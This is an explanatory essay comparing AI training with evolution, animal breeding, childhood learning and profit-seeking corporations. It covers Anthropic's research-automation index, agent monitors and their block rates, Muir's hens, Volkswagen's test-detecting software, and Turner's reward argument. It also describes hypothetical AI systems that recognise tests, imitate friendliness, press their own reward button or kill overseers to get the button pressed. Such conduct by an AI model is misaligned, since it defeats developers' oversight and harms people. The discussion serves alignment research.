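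Mowshowitz is therefore right that the human case is some evidence for anyone less than certain of Pope's explanation, though it may be weak evidence. G is a claim about learning systems in general, so it can't be used to predict when an AI might jump or how far. Mowshowitz accepted that if the human outcome was bound to happen, people should discuss the mechanisms instead of citing the outcome. He remained puzzled about why Pope's parallel requires a learner billions of times faster than the process that built it. The practical danger doesn't require that much speed, since a system only has to change faster than its overseers can respond.

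### AI systems that make their own training data

Pope considers the loop in which AI systems improve their training data riskier, because he thinks models get their values mostly from data. A model produces many answers, a checker scores them, and developers train the next model on the best. They can repeat this for as long as the checker can tell better answers from worse ones. The rules of chess settle who won, and software can verify a formal mathematical proof, but no quick test can decide which of two scientific theories or military strategies is better. Pope expects that in most fields the scores will eventually diverge from real quality and the gains will stop. Mowshowitz worries that the model will also inherit the checker's flaws and that later rounds will amplify them.

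Steven Byrnes thinks this underrates judgement. In *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* (2025), he divides progress into producing and transmitting ideas, selecting the good ones, and building on them. Pope's account of culture deals mainly with transmission. Mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper would come out knowing more mathematics, without new data or proof-checking software, because they can tell which ideas are coherent and can get better at telling. Byrnes thought that publicly available models did not yet combine all these abilities to any significant degree, though he warned that this could change quickly. When an AI combines them, he expects it to go far beyond existing human knowledge. He would bet that the transition will be more gradual than a single training run, perhaps lasting a couple of years.

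Abilities of this kind keep changing the options a system has, and its good behaviour might fail as those options change. Byrnes also describes the opposite view, held by Pope and the AI researcher Beren Millidge, that people can often say what they want long before anyone knows how to achieve it. Byrnes, for example, does not know how to make a devastating plague but knows that he opposes making one. An AI could likewise learn preferences about actions it cannot yet take. Byrnes replies that the AI's motive to follow those preferences would also have to survive repeated changes in its ideas and options. Neither view depends on what happened to early humans.

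### AI systems that do AI research

Evidence about the other loop comes directly from AI companies, and interpreting it requires no analogy with evolution. Pope predicted that progress would accelerate sharply around the time that AI systems contribute more to AI research than people do. In September 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published an index of how much of its own research Claude does. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude "leads" 26 percent of the work, up from less than 1 percent in February. Leading means completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. In more than 90 percent of the work, Claude at least collaborates, which includes doing large parts of a task under close human direction. Anthropic found no area in which Claude works without people.

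The rise is steep, but the index measures who does the work, not how fast AI improves. It also depends on where the thresholds between levels of automation are set. If many tasks were just below the threshold for "leads", a small improvement in Claude could move them all above it at once. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports that Anthropic compiled about 15,000 tasks from internal records and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude then investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and separate Claude models rated the degree of automation. Using the same family of models to do the work and to grade it could introduce shared errors. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* reports that Anthropic plans to embed third-party evaluators with access comparable to that of its employees, so outsiders may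 be able to check such figures in future.

A large share of automated work can produce a much smaller gain in speed. Anthropic has run into this already, as The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes. Claude writes code so quickly that human review of the code has become the bottleneck. The general rule is Amdahl's law. If AI makes a share p of the work s times as fast and the rest takes as long as before, the whole becomes faster by a factor of

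1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p/s)

If Claude did 26 percent of the work instantly and changed nothing else, research would go only 1.35 times as fast. Making 90 percent of the work 2.25 times as fast would double the overall speed. These figures are only a rough guide, because they assume that tasks follow one another and that shares of work match shares of time. But they show why the jump from 1 to 26 percent could bring only a small acceleration, and why the much larger share of collaborative work may matter more.

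Even a doubling of research speed would not guarantee a runaway loop, because later improvements may be harder to find. If each doubling of AI ability makes research f times as fast, and each new doubling needs g times as much research as the last, then each doubling takes g/f times as long as the one before. Starting from 12 months, with f = 1.5 and g = 2, the next two doublings take 16 and about 21 months, so progress slows even though AI is speeding up the research. With f = 2 and g = 1.5, they take 9 and 6.75 months, and an endless series of doublings would take four years in total. Shortages of chips or the time needed for experiments would stop any real series well before that. Anthropic's index does not measure f or g.

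Earlier evidence from Anthropic was less informative. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reviewed the automated research section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. A survey about the use of the model provided little evidence about overall risk, partly because of its sample size and wording. METR also found that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that research could speed up substantially before it was fully automated. The review covers only Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models, so it is not evidence about later ones.

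If the loop speeds up, alignment methods will have to keep working as AI systems change how developers build models. Pope compared eight such methods with eleven recent technical advances and expected none of the advances to conflict catastrophically with any of the methods, though he thought methods that rely on a network's internal structure might need rebuilding. He based this prediction on experience and urged researchers to test it. Most of the advances were improvements in efficiency or design, such as more compact ways to store numbers, so they are weak evidence about what would happen if an AI discovered a very different way to learn.

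Developers can also monitor AI systems and block their actions, which natural selection cannot do. In August 2026, about 30,000 agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on a computer, were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. Mint reports that an automatic monitor checks every action before it takes effect. The monitor blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions that month. A second system checks transcripts afterward and flags roughly 100,000 a week, of which people see about 50. This is far more supervision than Pope's third condition for a human-style jump would allow, but AI systems do most of it, and the block rate does not show how many harmful actions the monitor missed.

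## Selective breeding and childhood learning as closer comparisons

Some researchers prefer to compare AI training with animal breeding because people direct both, whereas nobody directs natural selection. A breeder chooses the trait and the conditions. Other researchers prefer to compare training with the learning a brain does within one lifetime, because that learning, like training, changes the same system that acts.

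### Breeding for a chosen trait

Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training AI systems on human preferences, proposed the breeding comparison in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, his 2022 reply to *AGI Ruin*. He considers natural selection a weak analogy mainly because developers can deliberately shape training. In his thought experiment, someone breeds humans for friendliness and *corrigibility*, a willingness to accept correction. He thinks these people would quite likely be friendly and corrigible across the current range of human behaviour. If the smartest of the friendly people kept running the programme carefully, he thinks it might not break down until people's abilities far exceeded those of humans today.

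This forecast relies on the breeders aiming for something simple like docility, which Christiano thinks is much easier to breed into a creature than concern for a precise and complicated goal. The forecast also relies on the overseers improving along with the creatures they oversee. AI developers could do something similar by using each model to help train and test a slightly more capable one. They can also create situations in which the intended goal and its likely substitutes call for different actions, such as a test in which the model appears to be unobserved. Our ancestors' evolution included no such deliberate tests. Christiano calls his conclusion tentative and expects the breeding to fail at some point.

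Dogs are the obvious real case. Compared with wolves, they have smaller adrenal glands and lower resting levels of the stress hormone cortisol, and their levels of oxytocin, a hormone involved in bonding, respond strongly to human faces. An essay from Human Progress, a project of the Cato Institute, argues that blind selection tends to produce selfishness, whereas dog breeders have selected ruthlessly against aggression. The breeds that do attack people are mostly ones bred to be aggressive. People who prefer this comparison say we should ask how well dogs behave in the environments people chose for them, not whether they pursue genetic fitness in every possible environment. They would judge a language model by the same standard.

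The history of dogs is a poor experiment, though, because it has no control group and much of the early change may have happened without anyone planning it, as bolder wolves fed near human camps.

### The Russian foxes

In 1959 the Soviet geneticist Dmitri Belyaev began breeding silver foxes to imitate the change from wolf to dog. Lyudmila Trut ran the experiment in Novosibirsk, starting with 30 males and 100 females, mostly from a fur farm in Estonia. The researchers did not train the foxes and kept their contact with people brief, so that any change would come from breeding. An experimenter tested each pup monthly, from the age of one month to six or seven months, by offering it food by hand while trying to stroke it. Foxes that fled or bit went into the lowest class, those that put up with handling into the middle class, and those that wagged their tails and whined into the top class.

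By the sixth generation, the researchers had to add an "elite" class for pups that whimpered for attention and licked the experimenters. Elite pups made up 18 percent of the tenth generation and 35 percent of the twentieth. By 1999, when Trut published an account, they made up 70 to 80 percent. She reported that only about 5 percent of males and 20 percent of females became parents. The team also bred a separate line for aggression, and it became more aggressive. When researchers transplanted embryos between tame and aggressive mothers, the pups behaved like their genetic mothers.

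The tame foxes also had more white patches and curled tails than other farm foxes, and some had floppy ears, although nobody had selected for these features. Belyaev thought that selecting for tameness had produced them. In 2020, Kathryn Lord and colleagues challenged this in *The History of Farm Foxes Undermines the Animal Domestication Syndrome*. They traced the founding animals back to Prince Edward Island in Canada, where farmers had bred foxes since the late nineteenth century. Photographs taken there decades before Belyaev started show tame foxes with white patches. The patches may have come with the founders and spread by chance in a small population. Trut and her colleagues replied that the foxes they started with were far from tame.

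The criticism weakens the claim that tameness brings a set of other traits with it, and it means the foxes did not go from wild to tame in a few generations. It weakens the finding about behaviour much less, because the tame and aggressive lines came from similar farm stock and changed in opposite directions.

The foxes support Christiano's idea that selecting directly for friendly behaviour can produce it. But the breeders wanted foxes that reacted well to people and tested how they reacted to people, so the proxy was almost the same as the goal. The foxes also didn't know that their reactions would decide whether they bred, whereas a language model can recognise a test and may know what its developers hope to see.

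### Muir's hens

Egg producers want a cage of hens to lay many eggs. If they breed from the best individual layers, they may select hens that lay more than their cage-mates by pecking them and keeping them from the food.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that nine hens share a cage and k of them are bullies. A gentle hen lays 5 − 0.5k eggs a week, because each bully reduces her laying by half an egg. A bully lays 6 − 0.5(k − 1), because only the other bullies affect her. In any mixed cage, a bully therefore lays 1.5 more eggs than a gentle hen, and a breeder who picks the best layer always picks a bully. But nine gentle hens lay 45 eggs a week in total, while nine bullies lay 18, so a breeder who picks the best cage instead will favor gentle hens.

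William Muir, a geneticist at Purdue University, tested selection on whole cages of hens in an experiment that began in 1982. He housed the daughters of each male together, without trimming their beaks, and kept or rejected each family as a group. Annual mortality fell from 68 percent in the second generation to 8.8 percent in the third. Over the experiment, average survival rose from 169 to 348 days of the year, and the number of eggs per hen housed rose from 91 to 237. By the fourth generation, the hens died at about the same rate as unselected hens that lived alone.

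The published comparison was between Muir's line and a commercial strain whose breeders had selected largely for individual production. When twelve hens with untrimmed beaks shared a cage, nearly 90 percent of the commercial birds died, compared with about 20 percent of Muir's. The two strains had different ancestors, so their breeding methods may not explain all of the difference. In popular accounts, Muir bred the second line himself from the best layer in each cage, and after six generations only three of nine hens in a cage were alive. Muir later ran a cleaner test with Japanese quail. Body weight rose when selection counted a bird's effect on its cage-mates, but selection that ignored this effect increased mortality and did not raise body weight.

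The hens in each of Muir's cages were also related. By Hamilton's rule, selection among families favours restraint towards sisters more easily than towards strangers, so the method might work less well with unrelated cagemates.

Muir's hens illustrate the risk of outer misalignment in AI. Selecting harder or more accurately for individual laying would only have produced hens that were better at bullying. A developer makes a similar mistake by rewarding a model for each user's approval when some of its behavior harms other people. Muir fixed the problem within a few generations by changing what he measured. But the damage was easy to notice because there were dead hens in the cages, whereas human raters cannot penalize a model for harm they never see.

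### A friendly dog with much greater abilities

A dog that loves its owner may not want what the owner wants. If someone made such a dog superintelligent, it might build a world full of happy dogs and replace humans with companions that were better at playing with it. Ordinary dogs cannot do this, so breeders have had no chance to select against dogs that would.

Defenders of the comparison answer that breeders could make dogs superintelligent gradually and keep selecting for concern about human interests. Christiano similarly says that developers can keep training AI as its abilities grow, without relying on one big transfer from weak systems to strong ones.

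Max Harms, a colleague of Yudkowsky and Soares at MIRI, accepts that an intelligent designer differs from evolution in an important way, because it can check, anticipate and adapt. He doubts this will be enough, because developers would have to prepare a model for technologies that do not exist yet. His example is a person who has become a computer program and edited themselves until they want only to earn money as an accountant, though they still remember meals and walks. Harms says almost nothing in a language model's training prepares it for deciding how to treat such a being, just as nothing in our ancestors' lives prepared them for condoms. He also does not see AI companies deliberately designing their training data around such cases.

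A member of MIRI's staff replied differently, arguing that selection for tigers that are hard for prey to see could leave them bright orange, because deer and antelope are bad at telling orange from green. Breeders can also get an unwanted trait, such as the breathing problems of pugs and bulldogs, along with the one they wanted. The staff member added that a dog breeder starts from a familiar animal that can only vary so much, while an AI system can vary in ways nobody has thought to check. A critic answered that training gives much finer control than breeding, since nobody could breed a dog to speak perfect English.

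Both points seem right. Fine control helps developers get the behaviour they can specify and score, while the tiger's coat concerns what happens where nobody is scoring. *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book, raises a related problem. It argues that a system can predict what drunk people will say without getting drunk, and can likewise imitate friendly creatures without becoming friendly. A friendly fox could not have passed its test by such imitation. The breeding comparison therefore gives a reason to expect good behaviour in familiar situations, but a weaker reason to expect it from a system that understands its breeders.

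### Learning within one life

Steven Byrnes rejected the evolutionary comparison for a different reason in his 2021 essay *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*. AI development would resemble human evolution only if programmers wrote an outer search and let it discover the algorithm that does the learning and thinking. Byrnes expects programmers to write the learning algorithm themselves and use automated search only to fill in some of the settings. In that case, the genome corresponds to the program's code and a human lifetime to the training run.

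One of his reasons is the time an outer search would take, since it can judge a learner only after the learner has had time to learn. If that took a month and the search needed a thousand consecutive rounds, the search would take 83 years. People who already know a good learning algorithm have little reason to wait. *Natural selection vs gradient descent*, a question posted on LessWrong, makes the same distinction. Natural selection shaped the brain's architecture, its initial state and its rules for learning, whereas gradient descent is itself a rule for learning that engineers chose.

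The division has exceptions. A language model can learn a new task from examples in its prompt while its parameters stay fixed. Gradient descent produced the procedure it uses to do this, without a programmer writing it, so training sometimes creates a second learning process inside the model.

Quintin Pope develops the lifetime comparison in *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”*. He believes that human values arise fairly simply as the brain learns from rewards and prediction errors, on principles close to those of deep learning. If he is right, the way children come to care about other people is better evidence about AI than the way evolution produced a taste for sugar. Blind people lack every innate reward that depends on sight, yet they seem to care about others as much as anyone else does, which suggests that values can stay much the same despite sizeable changes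 in the rewards that shape them.

Pope also answers the ice cream example. According to a reader's summary of his essay, there was no ice cream in the ancestral environment, so evolution had no opportunity to penalise a desire for it. Developers, by contrast, can penalise a model for unwanted behaviour that appears in training. This does not help with Harms's accountant, because developers would first have to imagine that case.

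### Reward and what a system wants

In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), the AI researcher Alex Turner criticises the assumption that a system trained on reward will want reward. His argument starts from what reward does inside the training algorithm. In a basic form of reinforcement learning, the update after an action is

Δθ = αR ∇ log π(a|s)

where π(a|s) is the probability that the system takes action a in situation s, R is the reward it then gets, and α is the step size. The reward only multiplies the update. It determines how strongly training reinforces whatever computation led to the action, and the system need not have been thinking about reward at all.

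Suppose a robot picks up a piece of litter with a probability of 20 percent and otherwise ignores it. A single parameter θ sets this probability through 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), so θ starts at about −1.39. If the robot picks up the litter and gets a reward of 1, the formula with α = 1 adds 0.8 to θ, which raises the probability to about 36 percent. In Turner's version, the robot was looking at litter and moving its arm when the reward came, so training strengthens the link between seeing litter and grabbing it.

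Suppose a trainer delivers the reward by pressing a button, and the robot could earn 1,000 by pressing it itself. If the robot never does so in training, that 1,000 is never used to update it. A clever robot might later work out what the button does, but Turner asks why it would want to press the button when all its past rewards reinforced thoughts about litter. He thinks people are similar. Most people know that certain drugs would produce an intense reward, but those who have never taken them usually do not organise their lives around getting some.

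The argument shows that wanting reward is not automatic, but not that it is unlikely. If the robot hits the button once by accident, it gets an enormous update in favour of doing so again. A language model may not need such an accident, since it has already learned about graders from its training text.

Turner's argument counts only against the prediction that AI systems will seek reward. A system that doesn't seek reward could still have a goal its designers didn't intend. Christiano agrees that training on a reward does not generally produce a system motivated by reward, but he adds that a capable AI with almost any motive might score well in training as a means to its own ends, like the dynasty founder who has twenty children.

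### The rewards that children are born with

One weakness of the lifetime comparison is that children are born with brains that reward food, warmth, company and the approval of others, and evolution tuned these rewards over a very long time. Parents can choose a school and decide what to praise, but they cannot choose what feels good to a child.

David Ackley and Michael Littman separated these two layers in a 1991 simulation of creatures that had to find food and avoid predators. Each creature had an action network, which chose its movements and learned during its life, and an evaluation network, which was fixed by its genes at birth and rated how well things were going. A creature with a bad evaluation network became steadily better at harmful things, such as running towards predators, because the network rated them as good. Learning well during life was useful only after many generations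 of selection had improved the evaluation network.

Developers act as both evolution and parents here, since they provide the innate rewards. They can leave out the rewards that human brains sometimes give for bullying, cheating and revenge. But nobody knows how to write down the innate rewards that help make most people kind. This worries Byrnes, who thinks the lifetime comparison is the right one. He expects an AI that learned as a brain does, but without something like human social instincts, to be ruthless by default. Twin studies lend his worry some support. They attribute roughly half of the variation in psychopathic traits to genes, which suggests that a good upbringing does not fully make up for inborn differences.

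| | Natural selection | Breeding | Learning in one life | Training a language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who picks the objective | Nobody | The breeder | Nobody picks the innate rewards; parents and others add praise and punishment | The developer |
| Who picks the conditions | Nobody | Mostly the breeder | Parents, schools, the child and chance | The developer in training, then largely users |
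| What training or selection changes | Genes | Genes | Connections in the brain that acts | Parameters of the network that acts |
| How precisely | Coarsely, through births and deaths | Coarsely, through the choice of parents | Finely, by rules that scientists only partly understand | Very finely, with a calculated change to each parameter |

Breeding is closest to AI training in the top two rows, and lifetime learning is closest in the bottom two. Combining the encouraging half of each comparison would overlook a difference in starting points. Dogs descend from wolves, which already lived in cooperative packs, and children inherit their social rewards. A language model starts from human writing, which gives it detailed knowledge of both kindness and manipulation. We can't learn from dogs or children whether that writing also shapes a model's motives the way innate rewards shape a child's.

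## Profit as a proxy for what society wants

Corporations are a better comparison than foxes or children for outer misalignment, where the fault is in the measure of success. Foxes and children are born with motives that nobody wrote down, whereas a company starts with a charter, operates under laws that people can amend, and keeps accounts that track its performance by a measure people chose.

### From Wiener to Russell

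In the 1950s, the mathematician Norbert Wiener compared organisations to machines in *The Human Use of Human Beings*. He retold a W. W. Jacobs story in which a father wishes for a hundred pounds, and a man from his son's employer brings him exactly that sum as consolation for the son's death at the factory. Wiener warned that a decision-making machine that cannot learn will be just as literal, and that one that can learn might not make the decisions we would have made. He applied the same warning to "machines of flesh and blood", such as armies, laboratories and corporations, because he thought that when an organisation uses people as cogs, it matters little that its parts are human.

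Wiener also expected industrialists to install automatic machinery wherever it promised quick profits, whatever the long-term damage, because lumber and mining companies had behaved that way before. But he blamed people for this. He considered the machines of his day far too crude to take control by themselves, and worried that some people would use them to control everyone else.

Quiet Babylon's 2013 blog post *The Singularity Already Happened; We Got Corporations* starts from a thought experiment about an AI that people reward by pressing a button. The AI behaves well until it is powerful enough to kill everyone and have the button pressed without them. The post suggests that the pursuit of profit was for a long time close to improving human lives but not identical to it, and that firms made money from better products until they could reshape the world instead. On this account, a proxy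 may work well only while the optimiser is weak. The post presents this as a hasty thought with about a million caveats and doesn't try to show when such a change happened.

In his 2017 talk *Dude, you broke the Future!*, the novelist Charlie Stross describes companies as "slow AIs". Companies have different stated goals, such as making cars or beer, but he says they share an implicit goal of bringing in revenue, since those that fail to do so go bust or get bought. They usually earn it by doing what they claim to do, but sometimes they change their surroundings so that the money comes in anyway. Carmakers, for example, paid lobbyists to win laws that favoured cars over buses and trams.

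The need to survive puts less pressure on companies than Stross's comparison of them to paperclip maximisers suggests. A company has to cover its costs, but if it makes a profit, it can use that money in many ways.

Ted Chiang, another science fiction writer, published *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear* (2017) in the same month. The essay discusses Elon Musk's example of an AI that is told to pick strawberries and covers the planet with strawberry fields. Chiang used to find it odd that such a clever machine would never consider whether its plan was a good idea. He calls this ability insight and thinks that corporations lack it. The people who run them presumably have it, but capitalism does not reward them for using it.

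In a Financial Times column reprinted by the NZ Herald, the computer scientist Stuart Russell asks readers to think of the fossil fuel industry as an AI system with a fixed objective of maximising its profit, and concludes that "it has won". Russell (2022) explains his concern about fixed objectives in *If We Succeed*. He argues that a catastrophe requires only a highly competent machine and people who cannot specify their preferences completely and correctly, and that the machine does not need to develop objectives of its own.

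The industry's profit objective explains part of the outcome in Russell's fossil fuel example, but less than he suggests. State-owned companies produce more than half of the world's oil, and they answer to governments that want jobs, revenue and influence as well as profit. Customers also wanted cheap energy. Without private oil companies, the world might still have burned a great deal of oil.

### Three morals drawn from the comparison

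Chiang concludes that corporations are the real danger. He thinks the fear of superintelligent AI is sincere but unfounded. In his view, billionaires imagine a machine that will stop at nothing because that is how they run their companies. Boing Boing (2017) attributes the same explanation to Stross.

Scott Alexander replied in Slate Star Codex's *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018). He agrees that corporations resemble misaligned AI. Facebook's staff, for example, know that people value meaningful friendships offline, but the company has no incentive to act on this knowledge. He doesn't think this resemblance makes corporations the real superintelligent AI, just as the resemblance between fusion power plants and stars wouldn't mean that stars are the real fusion plants and that engineers will never build one. He also points out that the theory of AI risk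 came from people like the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, and that Silicon Valley took it up later.

Alexander is right that sharing a mechanism with companies can't make AI safer. If companies do harm because they pursue a measure that leaves out some of what society wants, that is a reason to worry about other systems that do the same. But one of his readers replied that Chiang's essay is mainly about capitalism, and its claims about companies could be true whether or not AI is dangerous. Worries about companies and about AI also overlap, because companies are building the most powerful AI systems. O'Reilly expects these systems to inherit their makers' objectives.

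The comparison can also be reassuring. People have lived with corporations for centuries and have mostly grown richer, so they could presumably live with AI systems that are misaligned to a similar degree. That conclusion depends on AI systems having limits similar to those of companies, which need employees who can refuse, resign or talk to a journalist. Corporate history provides no evidence about an optimiser without such limits.

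O'Reilly's third lesson is that governments can regulate AI as they regulate companies. He wants developers to register models above a certain level of power, follow mandatory best practices, and submit to regular audits and disclosure. But he bases this on examples of failure, such as Purdue Pharma, which successfully lobbied regulators to limit the warnings planned for doctors who prescribed its opioid OxyContin, and marketed the drug as non-addictive. AI is also harder to audit than company accounts, because auditors can count money but have no agreed way to measure whether a model has learned the intended goal. Registration and disclosure may still be worth having, but they would not solve this measurement problem, which is the hardest part.

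Russell prefers to change the objective. According to *Stuart Russell's 2021 Reith Lectures on 'Living with Artificial Intelligence'*, a summary on a socialist website, he thinks it silly to blame corporations when "we're the ones who wrote the rules". Economists have written a good deal about which rules make profit a reliable proxy for what society wants.

### When profit tracks welfare

A baker can profit from a loaf only if somebody will pay more for it than it costs to make. Competition keeps the price near the cost, so nearly everyone who values the loaf at more than its cost can buy one. In that situation, a baker who cares only about money serves the customers well.

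This result depends on several conditions. Sellers must compete, or they can raise the price by making less. Buyers must know what they are getting, and patients taking OxyContin often did not. And there must be no *externality*, a cost or benefit that falls on people outside the transaction and so is missing from the price, like the cost DuPont's neighbours bore.

Suppose customers buy Q units of a chemical when the price is 100 − Q. Each unit costs its maker 20 and does 30 worth of harm to people downstream.

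Under competition, the price falls to 20, and buyers take 80 units. But each unit costs society 20 + 30 = 50, so society does best if production stops at 50 units, where the last unit is worth 50 to its buyer. The other 30 units cost society more than they are worth to their buyers. The excess grows from 0 on the first of them to 30 on the last, so the total loss is ½ × 30 × 30 = 450.

A monopolist's profit is Q(100 − Q) − 20Q, or Q(80 − Q), which is highest at 40 units. That is 10 units too few, and society loses only ½ × 10 × 10 = 50. The monopolist restricts output to keep the price up, which happens to reduce pollution.

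| Market | Units | Price | Sellers' profit | Net benefit to everyone | Loss compared with the optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | 80 | 20 | 0 | 800 | 450 |
| Monopoly | 40 | 60 | 1,600 | 1,200 | 50 |
| Competition, tax of 30 a unit | 50 | 50 | 0 | 1,250 | 0 |
| Monopoly, tax of 30 a unit | 25 | 75 | 625 | 937.5 | 312.5 |

The net benefit is the most buyers would have paid, minus production costs and the harm. The tax does not reduce it, because someone else receives that money. Without any harm, competition would be ideal and monopoly would cause a loss of 800. A tax equal to the harm fully corrects the competitive market but makes the outcome under monopoly worse, because the monopolist was already producing too little. Correcting one fault in a proxy can therefore do damage if another fault was offsetting it.

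Pursuing profit more effectively does not always do more harm either. Suppose the monopolist finds a way to save 10 a unit. It then makes 45 units, and its profit rises from 1,600 to 2,025. The net benefit rises from 1,200 to 1,687.5 if the saving comes from a better process, but falls to 562.5 if it comes from dumping waste that raises the harm from 30 to 55 a unit. The profit is the same in both cases, so the company's accounts would not show which had happened.

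Likewise, developers cannot tell from a higher reward whether a language model has become more helpful or just better at impressing raters. They have to check in some other way, as a regulator would by testing the river.

Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom*, apply this reasoning to AI. They distinguish *direct alignment*, in which a system pursues goals consistent with its operator's, from *social alignment*, which takes into account everyone the system affects. In one example, Mark builds a recommendation model to maximise engagement on a social network, and keeps it running after he finds that it sharply increases political polarisation. The model did what Mark wanted, so better techniques for aligning models with their operators would not have helped. Korinek and Balwit think such cases need social norms, laws and other outside intervention.

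### What the law asks of directors

O'Reilly's "overriding command" to raise profits sounds like a legal duty. The economist Milton Friedman gave the best-known defence of that command in a 1970 New York Times Magazine article. He argued that an executive is an employee of the shareholders and should run the business as they wish, which will generally mean making as much money as possible. But he added that executives must follow the basic rules of society, in both law and ethical custom, a condition that a paperclip maximiser doesn't have.

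The classic American case is Dodge v. Ford Motor Company, which the Michigan Supreme Court decided in 1919. Henry Ford had stopped paying special dividends despite a company surplus of more than $100 million. He cut the price of a car from $440 to $360 and planned a large new plant, saying he wanted to spread the benefits of industry to more people. The Dodge brothers, who owned a tenth of the shares, sued. The court stated that a business corporation exists primarily for the profit of its stockholders, and ordered a dividend of about $19 million. But it let Ford build the plant, reasoning that judges are not business experts.

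Courts' deference to directors became the *business judgment rule*, which presumes that directors acted in good faith, on adequate information and in the company's interest. In 1968 a shareholder of the Chicago Cubs baseball team complained that the club's president, Philip Wrigley, refused to install floodlights for night games. Wrigley allegedly thought that baseball was a daytime sport and that night games would hurt the neighbourhood. An Illinois court dismissed the case, reasoning that a decent neighbourhood might be good for the club in the long run. Directors can defend almost any generous decision by arguing that it might eventually benefit the company.

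Courts give less protection to directors who openly reject profit. In 2010 a Delaware court struck down a measure that the owners of Craigslist, a classified-advertising site, had adopted against eBay, a minority shareholder, partly to preserve the site's public-service culture. The judge held that directors of an ordinary for-profit corporation could not use such a measure to protect a policy that openly rejected raising the company's value for stockholders.

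In Burwell v. Hobby Lobby (2014), the US Supreme Court allowed a family-owned chain of craft shops to refuse, on religious grounds, to pay for certain contraceptives in its staff's health insurance. The majority observed that modern corporate law does not require companies to put profit above everything else, and that many do not. The case was about religious freedom, so the Court did not settle what directors owe to dissenting shareholders. But together with the business judgment rule, the majority's remark makes it hard to argue that directors have a strict legal duty to maximise profit.

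Companies also miss profits they could have made. The economists Stefano DellaVigna and Matthew Gentzkow found that most American food and drugstore chains charge nearly the same prices in rich and poor neighbourhoods, and estimated that this costs the median chain about $16 million a year. Managers' private interests explain some failures to maximise profit, and habit or a wish to seem fair could explain others.

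"Companies maximise profit" is a useful approximation, but its accuracy depends on the company's owners, its competition and the decision being made. Gradient descent applies its measure at every update and has no equivalent of the business judgment rule, so in training it may tie a network's behaviour to that measure more tightly than the law ties a company's behaviour to profit. But even tight control of behaviour in training does not determine which goal the network learns, as the example of the maze with red doors shows.

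### Whether a firm is an agent at all

Christian List and Philip Pettit argue in *Group Agency* (2011) that groups can have views of their own, starting from a problem about voting. Their argument is a possible reply to a sceptic who says that only people have goals and that "DuPont wanted profit" is shorthand for what some executives wanted.

Suppose a board of three directors agrees to install a filter if and only if the factory's emissions are dangerous and the filter would work.

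| | Are the emissions dangerous? | Would the filter work? | Install it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Carla | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each director is consistent, but the board contradicts itself because a majority accepts each reason for installing the filter and a majority votes against installing it. To be consistent, the board can let the votes on the reasons decide and install a filter that two of the three directors oppose, or it can follow the vote on the filter and reject a reason that most directors accept.

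List and Pettit proved in 2002 that no voting rule can guarantee complete and consistent group judgements on linked questions like these if it accepts every consistent combination of individual views, counts all members equally and treats every question the same way. A group that has to act consistently over time must therefore sometimes adopt a position that most of its members reject. List and Pettit conclude that a well-organised group can be an agent in its own right, although it consists only of its members and the arrangements among them.

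The argument shows that a firm's views can differ from those of the people in it, so a company may not be kind even if its directors are. It does not show that a firm must want profit, since a charity's board could face the same vote.

Korinek and Balwit use a much looser test: something is an agent whenever it is useful to describe it as pursuing goals. Most companies pass this test, and many neural networks would too. Hubinger and colleagues require an internal search guided by an explicitly represented objective. A company whose staff rank projects by expected return comes close to meeting this requirement, because anyone with access can read the objective in a spreadsheet. Researchers have no comparable document for a neural network.

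### Exxon and the climate

Exxon's handling of climate change tests Russell's example in a single firm. Its scientists began modelling global warming in the late 1970s. In 2023 Geoffrey Supran, Stefan Rahmstorf and Naomi Oreskes compared the projections those scientists reported between 1977 and 2003 with later temperatures. They judged 63 to 83 percent of the projections accurate. The projections averaged 0.2°C of warming per decade, about what has happened since.

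Exxon expressed more doubt about climate change to the general public than in its internal documents. In 1997 its chief executive, Lee Raymond, told an oil conference in Beijing that the earth was cooler than twenty years before. In a 2017 study, Supran and Oreskes checked whether 187 documents from Exxon, Mobil and the merged company acknowledged that climate change is real and caused by people. Among documents that took a position, about 80 percent of the internal ones and 83 percent of the peer-reviewed papers did so. Only 12 percent of the editorial-style newspaper advertisements did, while 81 percent expressed doubt.

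ExxonMobil rejects the charge that it misled the public. One objection to the 2017 study is that Exxon did much of the research while Mobil ran many of the advertisements, and the two companies merged only in 1999. Supran and Oreskes later reported that each company had publicly cast doubt on climate science. In 2019 a New York judge cleared ExxonMobil of deceiving investors about how it accounted for future climate costs, a separate question from whether it misled the public.

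The worked market shows the financial motive for encouraging doubt. A tax of 30 a unit would reduce the monopolist's profit from 1,600 to 625, so the monopolist could justify paying up to 975 to prevent it, whatever the effect on anyone else. Exxon could similarly gain from public doubt that delayed limits on carbon. When companies can influence the rules meant to make profit a better measure of what society wants, improving that measure becomes a political contest.

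### Volkswagen's emissions software

In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of programming diesel cars to cheat on emissions tests. The software detected laboratory tests from the steering wheel's position, the speed, the engine's running time and the air pressure. The cars ran their full emission controls only during tests, and on the road they emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides, gases that damage the lungs.

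About 11 million cars worldwide had the software, including nearly 600,000 in the United States. Researchers at West Virginia University had exposed the gap by testing cars on ordinary roads with portable equipment, and found that one model emitted 15 to 35 times the limit. Steven Barrett and colleagues estimated that the excess pollution in the United States from 2008 to 2015 would cause about 59 early deaths. A later study by Guillaume Chossière and colleagues estimated about 1,200 early deaths in Europe from the excess pollution of cars sold in Germany. Volkswagen has paid more than €30 billion in fines, compensation and repairs.

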